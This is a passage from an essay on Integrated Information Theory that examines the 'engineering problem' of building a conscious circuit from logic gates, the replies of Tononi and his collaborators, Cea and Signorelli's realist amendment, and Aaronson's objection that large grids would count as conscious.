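Blackmon also notes the odd consequence that people who knew IIT was true could infer, merely from being conscious, that no larger system containing them had more integrated information than they did. He proposes dropping the exclusion postulate and letting conscious systems overlap, though he accepts that consciousness would still not be fully intrinsic, because of the background conditions.

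IIT's proponents could also deny that the embedded pair exists, which would leave no unconscious duplicate to explain. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, consider this move and find support for it in Tononi's writings. They also ask whether some existing things would then be composed of things that do not exist, and how the embedded pair could have cause-effect power if it does not exist. These questions anticipate the engineering problem by three years. The problem is hard to avoid because the same claim, that the parts of a complex do not exist, protects IIT from Blackmon's duplicates.

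The 2.0 version of the intrinsicality problem allows that a conscious being can depend on its surroundings. The objection is that, according to IIT, some of those surroundings do not exist. By contrast, a person can stop being the tallest in the room only because of someone who is really there. A defender might reply that AB loses to AC, which does exist once it has won. But AB already depends on C before anyone changes C, because AB's original score of 0.32 is calculated with C off, when C is neither a complex nor part of one.

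### An external world made of other experiences

One of IIT's starting assumptions is realism, the view that "something exists (and persists) independently of our own experience". Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, argue that this assumption conflicts with the theory's claim that only experiences truly exist. If there is nothing but experience, it is hard to see what could exist independently of it.

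The argument relies on the difference between reducing a thing and eliminating it. Biologists who reduce genes to DNA still believe in genes, since "gene" and "stretch of DNA" refer to the same thing. Chemists eliminated phlogiston, the substance once supposed to explain burning, because the word turned out to refer to nothing. According to the 2023 paper, IIT reduces a complex to an experience, which the theory's mathematics describes from outside, but eliminates loose gates, rocks and bodies.

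The best evidence for this reading is Tononi's account of free will. He argues that people, not their neurons, cause their actions, because people truly exist and their neurons do not. If neurons had a lesser but real existence, they might still compete with the person as causes.

Cea and colleagues consider three ways to reconcile realism with this picture and reject them all. One is to treat realism as a working rule for scientists, with no bearing on what exists. They reply that a researcher who acts as if there were an external world still relies on a claim about what exists, even without believing it.

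Another reply is that gates and rocks do exist, but only extrinsically, meaning for an observer. Realism about something, however, requires that it exist whether or not anyone has it in mind. Otherwise, one could be a realist about unicorns by saying that they exist for whoever imagines them.

The remaining option follows Kant in holding that physical things have a nature of their own that nobody can know. This does not fit what Tononi and his collaborators have written. They claim that unconscious things have no existence of their own, and they present the great divide as a difference in how things exist rather than in what we can know about them.

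The paper's own solution is that the external world is real and exists independently of any one person's experience, but consists of other experiences, which belong to other people, animals and any simple systems that qualify. Fallon and Blackmon had suggested a similar reading, in which the universe is a system of interacting cause-effect structures.

This makes IIT consistent with realism and avoids solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. But it makes the engineering problem worse, because if the external world consists entirely of experiences, the loose gates are not part of it and the engineer has no real materials to work with. In 2023, Cea, Negro and Signorelli called this the most plausible interpretation of IIT. A year later, they used the engineering problem to argue that IIT's account of existence needed revision.

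### Creation, dependence and mismatch

The engineering problem combines three complaints that call for different answers. The most dramatic, that the engineer creates a mind from nothing, is also the easiest to resist. The engineer starts with loose gates, which pass IIT's own test of physical existence because they respond when someone changes their inputs and change other things in turn. A defender can say that denying that a gate "truly exists" means only that it is not an entity in its own right. The gate might instead be an observer's description of something, or a collection of much smaller conscious entities, but in either case the mind did not come from nothing.

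The complaint that the real depends on the unreal applies even when nothing is created. It applies to AB as soon as C is one of its background conditions, and it would apply to a person whose complex receives signals from nerve cells outside it, if those cells do not truly exist. *Only consciousness truly exists?* anticipates the reply that a conscious being depends on unconscious things only "operationally", meaning in an experimenter's account of manipulations and measurements, and not in reality. The critics respond that manipulating C ends one conscious being and brings another into existence. If an operation has that effect, it cannot be only part of an experimenter's description.

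A defender of IIT could still say that "switching on C" is the experimenter's name for a change in something that does exist. This would answer the objection, but only if there is such a thing. If only conscious things truly exist, that thing must be conscious, so the reply commits IIT to conscious entities smaller than C.

The hardest objection to answer is that IIT's mathematics does not match its account of existence. The calculation starts from a transition probability matrix in which units A, B and C all have the same standing, yet its result determines which of them truly exist. If the matrix describes powers that the units have independently of any observer, then unconscious units have powers of their own, and it is unclear why they should not count as existing. If the matrix only records what an observer finds, then the system's consciousness, which is supposed to be an absolute fact,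 depends on something that exists only for an observer.

Signorelli and colleagues find the same tension in IIT's explanations. The theory says that physical things exist in virtue of experience, but it also explains experience by physical things. They ask whether causal power is real in itself or only a tool for explaining experience, and argue that IIT's proponents have supported both answers.

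The two directions may be compatible. A doctor infers a fever from a thermometer, although the fever does not depend on the thermometer. In the same way, a defender could treat the transition matrix as evidence of an existing experience. This works well enough when a neuroscientist measures a living brain, but not when an engineer creates a conscious being by changing the wiring. Nobody can give a patient a fever by altering a thermometer's reading. If rewiring gates can produce a mind, the matrix must describe something real about the gates before the mind exists, and IIT's proponents need to explain what that is.

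## The theory's defence: to exist is not to be made of something

For Tononi, the transition table for the three gates records what an experimenter can do to some units and what the experimenter would then observe. It does not record three real things with power over one another, though it looks as if it does. In his view, what exists is the structure of causes and effects that the calculation derives from the table. Tononi and Boly put this as "existence is not constitution", meaning that to be is not the same as to be made of something. If they are right, the engineering problem rests on the false assumption that a conscious being is a construction and needs real building materials.

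### The substrate as a folded summary

Tononi and Boly describe a substrate as a folded version of what exists, like a tent in its bag or a compressed computer file. Pitching the tent adds no fabric, and working out a circuit's cause-effect structure adds nothing either, because the transition table and the current state already fix every distinction and relation in it. The folded form is useful because an experimenter can observe and manipulate units one at a time. Tononi and Boly apologise for saying that a substrate "supports" an experience, because the word suggests a house standing on its foundations.

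Tononi and Boly contrast their view with two others. According to the first, only the smallest physical units exist, such as particles with mass and charge. The second, which is more common among scientists, keeps the particles and adds further levels of reality, such as molecules, cells, brains and minds. Its supporters count minds as real because explanations of behaviour need them, and because different physical arrangements could produce the same mental state. Tononi and Boly object that the particles already determine what happens next, which leaves nothing for the mind to cause. Their own view rejects particles as the foundation of reality, so experience is no longer an extra level built on them.

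Tononi and colleagues accept that a researcher can work out an experience from its substrate by manipulating the units and calculating. They reject the further claim that the substrate exists first and produces the experience. They agree that an experience *supervenes* on its substrate, meaning that the experience cannot differ unless the substrate differs too, but they treat this as a fact about what a researcher would find, not about what exists. In their view, a conscious entity *supersedes* its substrate, meaning that it exists in the substrate's place.

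The standard example is a conversation, in which, Tononi and Boly write, a person is speaking to another person and no neurons are speaking to other neurons. Under the theory, the neurons in a conscious person's complex do not also exist, for two separate reasons. They do not exist as neurons because a substrate does not exist as such, and they do not exist as tiny conscious beings because exclusion rules that out. Under deep anaesthesia, however, the person's complex may break up, and many small entities may then exist over the same tissue.

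It is less clear whether the theory eliminates the neurons or only describes them better. In an earlier version of their essay on free will, Tononi and colleagues wrote that only the cause-effect structure exists, and "not also an associated physical substrate", which rules out the neurons. In the current version, what exists is the complex "unfolded into" that structure, which suggests that the neurons and the experience are one thing, first folded and then unfolded. Tononi and Boly also write that units exist "as constituents of a complex", whereas Tononi and colleagues deny that a conscious person's neurons exist even as constituents. The comparison with the tent supports the view that the neurons are only being described better, since a tent in its bag is as real as a pitched one.

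### The three gates before and after wiring

Applied to the idealised circuit, the defence gives a different answer at each stage.

| Stage | What the engineer finds | What exists for itself, at the scale of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Loose gates | Three gates, each responding to its own inputs | Nothing |
| Wired, in state 100 | Three gates responding to one another | One entity with a φs of 0.42 |
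| One update later, in state 001 | The same three gates | One entity, over the OR and XOR gates only, with a φs of 2 |

The loose gates already have cause-effect power in the basic sense, since each can respond to its inputs and switch on a lamp. But they are not unified as a group, and each gate by itself has zero integrated information. At this scale there is no cause-effect structure to unfold, so anything in the gates that exists for itself must be much smaller than a gate.

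The engineer then connects the gates and puts them in state 100. Someone with a voltmeter would still find three gates, now wired together. According to IIT, there is also a conscious entity, which consists of at most seven distinctions and the relations among them. The OR gate is not part of this entity. Its closest counterpart there would be a distinction that the gate specifies, which is a cause and an effect within the circuit.

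One update later, the AND gate drops out of the complex and again exists only for an observer, although nobody has touched it.

This deals with part of the engineering problem. On this account, the components of the finished mind are distinctions and relations, which exist because they belong to an experience. Gates are not among them, which answers the critics' objection that it is absurd for a real mind to have unreal components.

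Where the mind came from is harder to explain. The tent was in the bag before anyone pitched it, but the loose gates are not a folded form of the conscious entity. The engineer had to change how the gates affect one another before there was anything to unfold. If only the unfolded structure exists, it is unclear what the engineer changed.

Tononi and Boly have a general account of change, the "principle of becoming", under which a substrate's transition probabilities change only as a result of the states its units actually go through. Plugging in a jumper wire would then be a long series of changes of state among the smallest units in the hand, the wire and the board. This account describes the assembly without treating gates and wires as basic, but it still describes a change in a substrate, which the defence says does not exist as such.

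### How much existence the loose gates keep

Tononi and his collaborators allow unconscious things more reality than some of their slogans suggest. Tononi and Boly defend their realism by arguing that it explains why a room looks the same after a person closes and reopens their eyes, whereas solipsism explains nothing. In a footnote, they write that they use "genuine" for conscious existence "for lack of a better word", and that extrinsic existence is not "spurious" or "fake".

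Tononi and Boly also distinguish an apple on a table from the apple in the mind of someone looking at it. The apple in the mind exists intrinsically, as part of an experience. They see a resemblance to the philosopher George Berkeley's view that to be is to be perceived. But they say that, unlike Berkeley, they do not deny the apple on the table, which in their view exists extrinsically, as a tight collection of "ontological dust".

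The glossary by Grasso and colleagues makes a similar distinction among things that do not exist for themselves. A rock exists as an idea in people's minds, but it also exists physically, because anyone who manipulates it may find that it holds together. A cloud may not hold together in this way, even though people think of it as one thing. A chess set or a sports team can exist as a concept in someone's mind.

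These distinctions weaken one of the critics' comparisons. *Only consciousness truly exists?* likens extrinsic existence to that of an imagined unicorn. But a logic gate, unlike an imagined unicorn, can be wired to a lamp, and it responds to manipulation in ways that its owner may not expect, so it is closer to the rock.

The critics may also make extrinsic existence depend too heavily on actual observers. Signorelli and colleagues read the theory as saying that a loose gate exists only if a conscious entity observes or manipulates it. But Tononi and Boly define a substrate as units that someone *can* observe and manipulate, "at least in principle". This matters for the unconscious robot that wires gates from a sealed box, because those gates would respond if someone changed their inputs, even though nobody is observing them.

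A scientist can define length by what a ruler would show, and a plank that nobody measures still has a length. Likewise, IIT's "operational" definition of physical existence could describe how to find out what exists without implying that physical things depend on experimenters to exist.

But a plank has its length whether or not it is conscious, and something must likewise make it true that the gates in the box would respond. Tononi and colleagues treat every physical property as a disposition to respond in a certain way to what an experimenter does. The disposition must then belong either to the unconscious gates or to something smaller and conscious inside them.

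### If handling the parts is only operational

The critics expected the defence that a conscious being depends on its parts only "operationally", which they called the "ontology-operationalization dissociation" objection. *Only consciousness truly exists?* extends its reply about units A, B and C to building a circuit. If the components exist only from the experimenter's point of view, it is hard to see how connecting them could bring a conscious being into existence.

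This is a good reply to anyone who uses "operational" to mean "only in the experimenter's description", because redescribing three gates does not connect them. If a new being exists after the gates are connected, then connecting them was a real event and must have happened to something.

The reply is weaker against a defender who uses "operational" only to describe how people investigate the world, as IIT's realism seems to require. But that defender has conceded the critics' main point, that the table describes something that exists before the conscious being does.

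The remaining disagreement is about what that something is. Tononi and Boly require the units of a complex to be irreducible because "otherwise one could build something out of nothing". But this rule concerns the units of a finished complex and does not specify what they were before they formed it.

Tononi and his collaborators do not seem to have replied directly to the engineering problem. Tononi and Boly discuss criticisms about information, functionalism, feedforward systems, grids, dualism and panpsychism, but they do not discuss the engineering problem or cite the paper that named it. They say they chose the criticisms to illustrate common misunderstandings and did not aim to reply thoroughly.

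*IIT Wiki* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024), the theory's online reference work, doesn't help either. Version 1.0 is dated June 30, 2024, almost four months before the critics published their paper. It covers the theory's foundations and leaves the implications of its "intrinsic ontology" to a later release. Tononi is also preparing a book on those implications, *On Being*.

The closest thing to an answer is a passage from the wiki that Signorelli and colleagues quote. On this proposal, every atom either exists for itself or belongs to a unit of something that does, so that "extrinsic existence is grounded in intrinsic existence". This would give the engineer real materials if the tiny conscious entities it relies on are possible.

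### Two senses of "exist"

The engineering problem seems to depend on an ambiguity in the word "exist" that an earlier essay cleared up. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) write that to exist, in physical terms, is to have causal power and to be open to manipulation and observation. To exist *for itself*, a system must have causal power over itself and meet the theory's further requirements. A loose gate meets the conditions for existing, but not for existing for itself.

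If "truly exists" means "exists for itself", the critics' argument implies only that an engineer can make something conscious out of things that are not conscious. That is not a contradiction, and most neuroscientists would say much the same about the growth of a brain. The principle that nothing comes from nothing does not apply, because the engineer starts with gates that exist in the physical sense.

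The critics reach the more alarming conclusion only if "does not exist for itself" means "does not exist at all". If they move from one to the other without acknowledging it, they equivocate. A sleeping person who has no experience still exists, even though they do not exist for themselves at that moment.

The critics can answer that they did not introduce the stronger meaning. Tononi and his collaborators call the existence of neurons an illusion and write that bodies and rocks "do not properly exist". Tononi and Boly also ask in what sense a universe without consciousness would genuinely exist, and quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared such a world to "a play before empty benches". The comparison does not settle the matter, because actors can perform a play without an audience, and a world that existed for no one might still contain stars.

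The modest reading also creates a problem for IIT. Tononi and Boly suggest that some form of panpsychism may be a simpler starting point than physicalism, which seems to require the "brute emergence" of experience from things without experience. On the modest reading, the three gates appear to be a case of brute emergence, because there is no experience at the scale of the gates until they are wired together. Tononi and colleagues insist that their view leaves no room for emergence because the experience and the unfolded structure are identical. That identity explains why the experience needs no further cause once the structure is there, but not how a structure identical to an experience can come from an arrangement that had none.

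A defender could accept brute emergence, as many physicalists do, and the engineering problem would then be no worse for IIT than for those physicalists. But the defender would have to give up part of the case for putting consciousness first.

### Whether only conscious things can cause

IIT's account of free will makes the modest reading hard to keep. Tononi and colleagues argue that when a person decides to raise an arm, the decision is the cause. The decision exists as part of an experience, they argue, while the neurons do not exist in their own right, and "only what exists can cause". Many philosophers reason instead that if the person's neurons are enough to make the arm go up, the decision plays no part in causing it.

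They compare two ways a hand might go up. In the first, a person decides to ask a question. The chain of causes begins in the large conscious entity that includes the decision, and runs through the motor cortex and spinal cord to the muscles. In the second, the person is unconscious in deep sleep, and a chance burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand. The chain begins among many tiny entities, and no person causes the movement.

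When a rock rolls down a hill and hits an empty car, Tononi and colleagues call it "dust causing dust". They accept that people can still say the rock caused the damage, and that an analysis could identify the rock as an *extrinsic* cause. But they argue that the rock does not "properly" cause anything, because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself.

The principle sounds obvious because in ordinary language something that does not exist cannot do anything. It is much less obvious if "exist" means "exist for itself", because it then means that only conscious things can cause anything, which is the claim that needs an argument. One of Tononi and Boly's footnotes shifts between these meanings when it states that neurons "cannot cause anything because they do not even exist (intrinsically)". The conclusion follows only if "intrinsically" is removed, which leaves the much stronger premise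 that neurons do not exist at all.

A defender of IIT therefore cannot use both senses of "exist" at once. If unconscious things exist in a lesser but real sense, the engineer has real materials, but neurons may also be real causes of a person's actions. If unconscious things do not exist in any sense that would let them cause anything, the person is the only cause of their actions, but the engineering problem remains because the engineer's materials cannot cause anything either.

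The three gates show this even when nobody moves a wire or presses a switch. Suppose the wired circuit is in state 101, in which no set of the gates forms a complex, so nothing at the scale of the gates exists for itself. At the next update it goes to 111, and the AND and XOR gates form a complex with a φs of 2. The second state follows from the first according to the transition table, but if only things that exist for themselves can cause anything, the gates did not bring about the new conscious being.

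Tononi and Boly offer one possible answer in discussing unconscious processes. They suggest that when someone decides to speak and the words then come without further thought, many small entities outside the person's main complex carry out each step, and that each of these entities exists for itself to a minimal degree. Small entities inside the gates, if there are any, could play the same role in the circuit.

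Part of the account of free will does not depend on the claim that neurons do not exist. Tononi and colleagues distinguish causing an event from making it predictable. They describe two identical rows of dominoes that start to fall at the same moment. The fall of a domino in one row predicts the fall of the next domino in both rows, but causes only the one in its own row to fall. So even if a scientist could predict a person's every action from their neurons, it would not follow that the individual neurons caused those actions. In their analysis, several units can have a joint effect that none of them has alone, and a cause can be stronger at a larger scale than at a smaller one. A conscious decision could therefore be the best answer to what caused an action, even if the neurons are fully real.

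The milder reading of "supersedes" fits this well. If a person is their neurons unfolded, the person and the neurons are not rival causes of the arm's movement, just as a tent and its fabric are not rival causes of the shelter from rain. "We, and not our neurons" would then mean that the neurons act as a whole and that the whole is a person. This is a substantial claim about causation, but it does not imply that only conscious things can cause anything. A rock can still dent a car, and gates can still exist before anyone wires them together.

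## The proposal to keep the measure and let unconscious things exist

IIT could be revised to allow gates to exist before anyone wires them together. Cea and Signorelli propose this in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*. They still use φs to determine what is conscious, but not what exists. Under their position, which they call *causal-physical realism*, a system without consciousness may still truly exist, provided it has causal power.

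The proposal makes three changes to the theory's principles:

- It drops the principle of true existence, and the great divide of being along with it.
- It narrows the principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most", to a rule about consciousness: "what exists consciously is what holistically exists the most".
- It replaces the operational principle of being with a realist one: "to truly exist is to have causal power", whether or not a conscious experimenter is there to observe it.

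The proposal changes no equations, and the search for complexes runs as before. But when the search selects one set of units over another that overlaps it, the rejected set is now treated as unconscious rather than nonexistent. Cea and Signorelli cite a precedent in Einstein's use of non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians had developed before anyone read it as a description of spacetime.

Since the numbers stay the same, both versions of IIT make the same predictions about which brain regions and which patients are conscious. We cannot choose between them by measuring consciousness, so the choice depends on which makes better sense.

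### The three gates under the amended theory

The φs values for the idealised circuit are the same as before, but more things now exist.

| Stage | Conscious | Real but not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Loose gates | Nothing at the scale of gates | Each gate |
| Wired, in state 100 | All three gates as a whole (φs = 0.42) | Each gate taken singly |
| One update later, in state 001 | OR and XOR as a pair (φs = 2) | Each gate taken singly, and the trio (φs = 0.83) |
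| Wired, in state 101 | Nothing at the scale of gates | Each gate |

The engineer now starts with three real gates and ends with those gates plus a conscious whole. The unconscious robot with its sealed box is no longer a puzzle either. Real gates cause the circuit to go from 101 to 111 and the AND and XOR gates to become a conscious pair.

The amendment also helps with the pairs AB and AC. Switching on unit C still ends AB's consciousness, but C existed before it was switched on. AB also continues to exist without experience, much as a person does in dreamless sleep.

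This result depends on what counts as causal power. Cea and Signorelli suggest that, in IIT's technical terms, having intrinsic information may be enough to exist. A loose gate responds to its inputs and can affect other things, but it has no intrinsic information. Under the amended theory, the engineer's materials therefore exist only if power over other things counts as causal power, which the plain wording of the new principle allows.

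A generous test counts many things as existing, however. When the circuit is in state 100, for example, the OR and XOR gates as a pair have 2 ibits of effect information and about 0.14 of cause information, but their φs is zero. It is unclear whether the pair is a third thing in addition to the two gates. Cea and Signorelli want to avoid multiplying entities without restraint, but they leave cases like this to future research. They suggest that systems with zero φs and systems with positive φs presumably both exist, but that only those with positive φs have causal powers as wholes. In the earlier *Only consciousness truly exists?*, Cea, Negro and Signorelli were more cautious, and proposed granting objective existence to "at least some subset" of extrinsic entities.

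One solution would be to use causal power to test whether something exists and φs to test whether several units make up one further thing. The OR and XOR gates in state 100 would then be two things that don't make up a third. Tononi and his collaborators already use φs in roughly this way when they say that a rock holds together and a random sample of air molecules does not.

### Knowing that one exists and existing

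Cea and Signorelli found no systematic defence of the principle of true existence in the IIT literature. They reconstruct the intuition behind it as the idea that only consciousness truly exists, because it alone is certain of its own existence. They think this reasoning contains two errors.

One mistake is to confuse a sufficient condition for existence with a necessary one. Descartes's argument shows that anything conscious exists, but unconscious things may exist too, just as there are birds other than sparrows.

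The other mistake is to confuse existing with knowing that one exists. A conscious being may know that it exists, and a stone does not, but it is hard to see why a stone would need to know this in order to exist.

The first objection is stronger. The second makes existing "for itself" sound like self-knowledge, which IIT does not require. The three gates would not know that they exist, or anything else. Tononi and Boly say that existing for itself need not involve a self.

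A defender could therefore restate the principle without mentioning knowledge, by arguing that experience is the only case of existence anyone is directly acquainted with, so its properties are the best guide to what existing is. Tononi and Boly reason this way when they treat the axioms as essential properties of existence itself, and not only of experience. But we can't tell from a single case which properties it has because it exists and which it has because it is an experience. Existing for itself may well be one of the latter.

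These arguments leave the principle of true existence unsupported, though they do not prove it false. A defender can still ask what it would mean for something to exist with nobody there to experience it. Cea and Signorelli can answer that the thing would have causal power, which is how IIT itself defines physical existence.

### Consciousness as a new property of real parts

If loose gates are real and unconscious, and the wired trio is conscious, then consciousness seems to be a new property that appears when real parts interact. This is a form of *emergentism*, the view that some properties of a whole depend on its parts but can't be reduced to them. *Only consciousness truly exists?* mentions this option and cites earlier work by Cea and by Negro.

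In *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, Negro (2022) assumes that nothing at the bottom level of reality has experience, then asks how integrated information could both depend on the parts and be something over and above them.

Negro explains the dependence as *fusion*. When units form a complex, their causal powers merge into one, the system's integrated information, just as a sperm and an egg merge and neither survives as a separate cell. Negro prefers this to supervenience, in which the powers of the parts and of the whole exist side by side, because of a result by Erik Hoel and colleagues. They applied IIT's measures to small systems at different scales and found that integrated information can be highest when several elements count as one larger unit. They concluded that causation then occurs at the larger scale.

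To explain the independence, Negro proposes that the fused whole constrains what its parts do next, somewhat as a country influences its citizens. Integrated information cannot simply be a role that the parts fill. Being a mousetrap is such a role, and many devices can fill it. When a spring and a bar catch a mouse, their being a mousetrap adds nothing to what they do. If consciousness were a role of this kind, the gates that filled it would do all the causing.

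The two halves of the proposal are in tension, because if the parts' powers have merged, there seems to be nothing separate left for the whole to constrain. Negro replies that the neurons survive and only their powers merge, or perhaps only some of their powers, but accepts that a full answer needs a more detailed account of causal powers.

In the three-gate example, every entry in the transition table comes from applying one gate's rule to its two inputs. An OR gate in the system does exactly what an OR gate on its own would do with the same inputs. The whole therefore has nothing further to constrain, unless the constraint is just the wiring, which the engineer put there. If the whole did change a gate's behaviour, the table would be wrong, and so would the φs value of 0.42 calculated from it.

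Unlike a sperm and an egg, which stay fused, the AND gate's power would also have to fuse with the others in state 100, separate from them in state 001 and fuse again one update later.

Negro also sees emergentism as a reason to look for further conditions on consciousness, such as being an adaptive system that learns. Atoms would then be unconscious even if they had integrated information, and the three gates probably would be too. Adding such a condition is a bigger change than the 2025 amendments, because a maximum of φs would no longer be enough for consciousness. It would also only postpone the original theory's engineering problem, since an engineer can build a circuit that learns.

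### Why only the maximum should be conscious

IIT's defenders have their own reasons to resist the amendments. The first concerns exclusion, which Tononi and Boly justify as the outcome of a competition to exist. In the amended theory the losers exist too, so there is no such competition. The amended principle still implies that only the maximum is conscious, but without that justification.

In state 001, the trio's φs is 0.83, twice its value in state 100, when it was conscious. According to the original theory, the trio has no experience in 001 because it does not exist as an entity in its own right. According to the amended theory, it is a real whole and more integrated than when it was conscious. It is unconscious only because two of its gates have a higher φs as a pair, and it is not obvious why that should end the trio's experience.

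The natural fallback is the axiom of exclusion, that every experience is definite. But Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds the relationship between this axiom and the corresponding postulate unclear. A person's visual experience has a definite border, but a subset of the same neurons could still have a separate experience with its own definite border. The original theory has the same gap between axiom and postulate, which its claim about existence fills.

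Cea and Signorelli could keep exclusion as a basic rule with no deeper justification. Or they could drop it, as Blackmon recommends, and accept that three gates in state 001 contain at least two overlapping conscious beings.

### The neurons return as causes

The amendments also restore the existence of neurons, which the original theory denies in its defence of free will. Tononi and Boly warn that if neurons exist as such, it is hard to avoid concluding that consciousness is *epiphenomenal*, meaning it is present but has no effects.

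*Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) examines another argument by Tononi's group against explaining everything by the parts. An imaginary frog has two central neurons, one that fires for a bug on the left and one for a bug on the right. A large predator, the "super-bug", sets off both, and the frog jumps over it. According to Tononi's group, the two neurons together are a cause in their own right, and someone who considers them one at a time will miss it. Such a person could not tell this frog from two simpler frogs next to each other that each detect bugs on only one side and escape by luck.

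Sánchez-Cañizares replies that reductionists need not consider neurons one at a time and can include how they are connected, which differs between one frog and two. A connected system has powers that a heap of the same units lacks, but none beyond those of the units and their interactions. For example, the wired circuit alternates between 100 and 001, which its three gates would not do if unconnected, but the gates and their six connections fully account for this.

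The amended theory rules out the reply that the gates and connections do not exist as such, so it has to rely on the milder view that a whole and its parts do not compete as causes.

An amended theory could keep some of IIT's account of free will. Tononi and Boly predict that voluntary actions, unlike reflexes, start within the brain's main complex, and that deliberate actions involve a larger structure of causes than actions triggered by urges. Both predictions depend on the mathematics, not on whether neurons exist. The amended theory could still say that a person's decision raised their arm, but it could no longer say that their neurons didn't. Tononi and Boly would probably consider this a serious loss, because they want free will in a metaphysical sense and regard the practical freedom to act without duress as second best.

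### The older question of how experience arises

Tononi and Boly report that people who attend presentations of IIT commonly say they appreciate its foundations, then ask why a cause-effect structure would give rise to experience. Tononi and Boly consider this question a misunderstanding, because it assumes that the physical comes first and the mental emerges from it. Albantakis and colleagues, in a passage that Cea and colleagues quote, likewise contrast IIT with attempts to explain consciousness as something a material substrate generates.

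Under the amended theory, it makes sense to ask whether a conscious system can be built. The gates first exist without experience, and an experience begins when the engineer plugs in the last wire and sets the state. Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist philosopher, objects to this picture in Essentia Foundation's *In defense of Integrated Information Theory (IIT)*. He argues that no amount of integration explains how an unconscious system could suddenly become conscious, and that IIT cannot account for consciousness if it starts from physicalism.

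Cea and Signorelli could repeat IIT's reply that an experience and its cause-effect structure are identical, but their amendments make this reply harder to use. The trio in state 001 is real and irreducible, and one could calculate a structure from the causes and effects its parts have within it. If the trio is nevertheless unconscious, such a structure is not enough for experience, and something must explain why some systems that have one are conscious and others are not.

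They could also deny that experience must reduce to anything physical. Signorelli and colleagues argue that a model can explain the structure of experience without such a reduction. Negro leaves the question open, because emergentist IIT is compatible with a minimal physicalism, with the view that physical things have irreducible mental properties, and with some versions of the view that the basic level is neither mental nor physical.

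The amended theory answers the engineering problem because the engineer's parts are real and cause what happens. But it must also face the question of how experience arises from matter, which IIT's consciousness-first approach was supposed to avoid. Anyone who already believes that rocks and loose gates exist faced that question anyway, so for them the amendment is worth accepting.

The exchange is worse for Tononi, but how much worse depends on what the gates are made of. If nothing in them was conscious before the engineer wired them together, he has to answer the same question under the original theory. He avoids it only if the gates already consisted of smaller conscious entities, and even then he has to explain how one larger experience replaced them.

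## Which wirings qualify: grids, one-way copies and computers

In both the original and amended versions of IIT, whether a circuit is conscious depends heavily on its wiring, and some of the conclusions that follow are harder to accept than the one about the three gates. A large mesh of identical gates can score higher than a brain. Two controllers that run a tollbooth in exactly the same way can get different scores, and a computer that simulates a conscious circuit does not share its consciousness.

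### A grid that could outscore a brain

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for a system with a great deal of integrated information that nobody would call conscious. His first example multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed table of numbers, called a Vandermonde matrix. However one divides the list, each part of the result depends on the other part of the input as much as it possibly could. CD and DVD players use the same kind of arithmetic to correct errors. With a slightly altered matrix, and an early version of IIT's measure, Aaronson calculated

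$$\Phi=\frac n2\log_2 p$$

where each number on the list can take *p* values. This is half of all the information the system can hold. It grows in proportion to *n*, so a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

Aaronson had to alter the matrix because every way of dividing the original tied for weakest, which left Φ undefined. He used only half of the rows, each one twice, which halved the mixing of information but gave a definite and very high Φ. He took this as a sign that the definition was fragile, though IIT now has a rule for ties.

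Because IIT applies to physical parts, the calculation a matrix describes would have to be built as a circuit, and a real circuit could not easily connect every part to every other. Aaronson therefore used expander graphs, networks in which each gate has only a few wires but any sizeable group of gates connects to an even larger group. XOR gates wired this way also integrate information well. To answer the objection that his examples had no feedback, he proposed feeding each result back in as the next input.

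Aaronson discussed Tononi's reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014). Tononi accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that the gates could be wired in an ordinary square grid instead of an expander graph. Aaronson estimated that a grid of *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, because splitting it down the middle cuts one connection in each of its √*n* rows. A line of gates, however long, can be split by cutting one connection, so its Φ stays small. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ of roughly 1,000, and a large enough grid would exceed any fixed value, including a person's.

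For the engineering problem, this means that the engineer could make a highly conscious being by adding more of the same cheap part.

Tononi argued that common sense is unreliable in such cases, since it once led people to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we learn what a word means from clear cases. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong, because heat is whatever boiling water has more of. Likewise, he thinks a theory that implies a mesh of XOR gates is highly conscious must be about something other than consciousness.

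They also disagreed about the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, and Tononi counts this in IIT's favour because the cerebellum's modules have few connections to one another. Aaronson objected that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness. If Tononi rules this out because it is implausible, Aaronson can rule out the conscious grid for the same reason. Evidence from patients shows that the cerebellum contributes little to the experience people report, as IIT predicts. But it cannot show that a system unable to report anything, such as the grid, has no experience.

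### Blank walls and grids of neurons

In his exchange with Aaronson, Tononi argued from the experience of looking at a blank wall. That experience contains a great many places, even though it seems empty, and each is left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi argued that something physical must specify these relationships, and that a two-dimensional grid does. Aaronson asked why a rope should be any different, since its points also have an order and distances between them, yet IIT gives a line of gates almost no consciousness. He also joked that being able to smell a rose does not mean the rose can smell you, but later clarified that he did not think Tononi or Koch would infer that a thing is conscious from someone's rich experience of it.

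Haun and Tononi (2019) gave a more developed version of the argument, about grids of neurons. *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains their account. Any unbroken patch of a grid is irreducible, because dividing it always cuts a connection. Two separate patches do not together form an irreducible set, because they can be divided without cutting a connection. The unbroken patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in their visual field. The matching account of time relies on a directed chain of units, so one-dimensional wiring now has a role too.

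This is a better argument than the blank wall because it concerns a network inside someone who can report what they see. If a grid of neurons makes visual space feel extended, anyone who denies experience to a grid of gates should be able to say what the neurons add. But we would also expect patches and regions to match if the grid only supplied spatial information to a larger conscious system, so the match doesn't show that a grid would feel anything by itself.

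In another defence, Barrett and colleagues accept that Φ grows without limit as an inactive grid gets larger, but point out that the grid would experience empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. This experience would also never change, because a grid of inactive gates stays inactive. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much Φ varies over time and how complex the cause-effect structure is. The grid would score very low on most of these.

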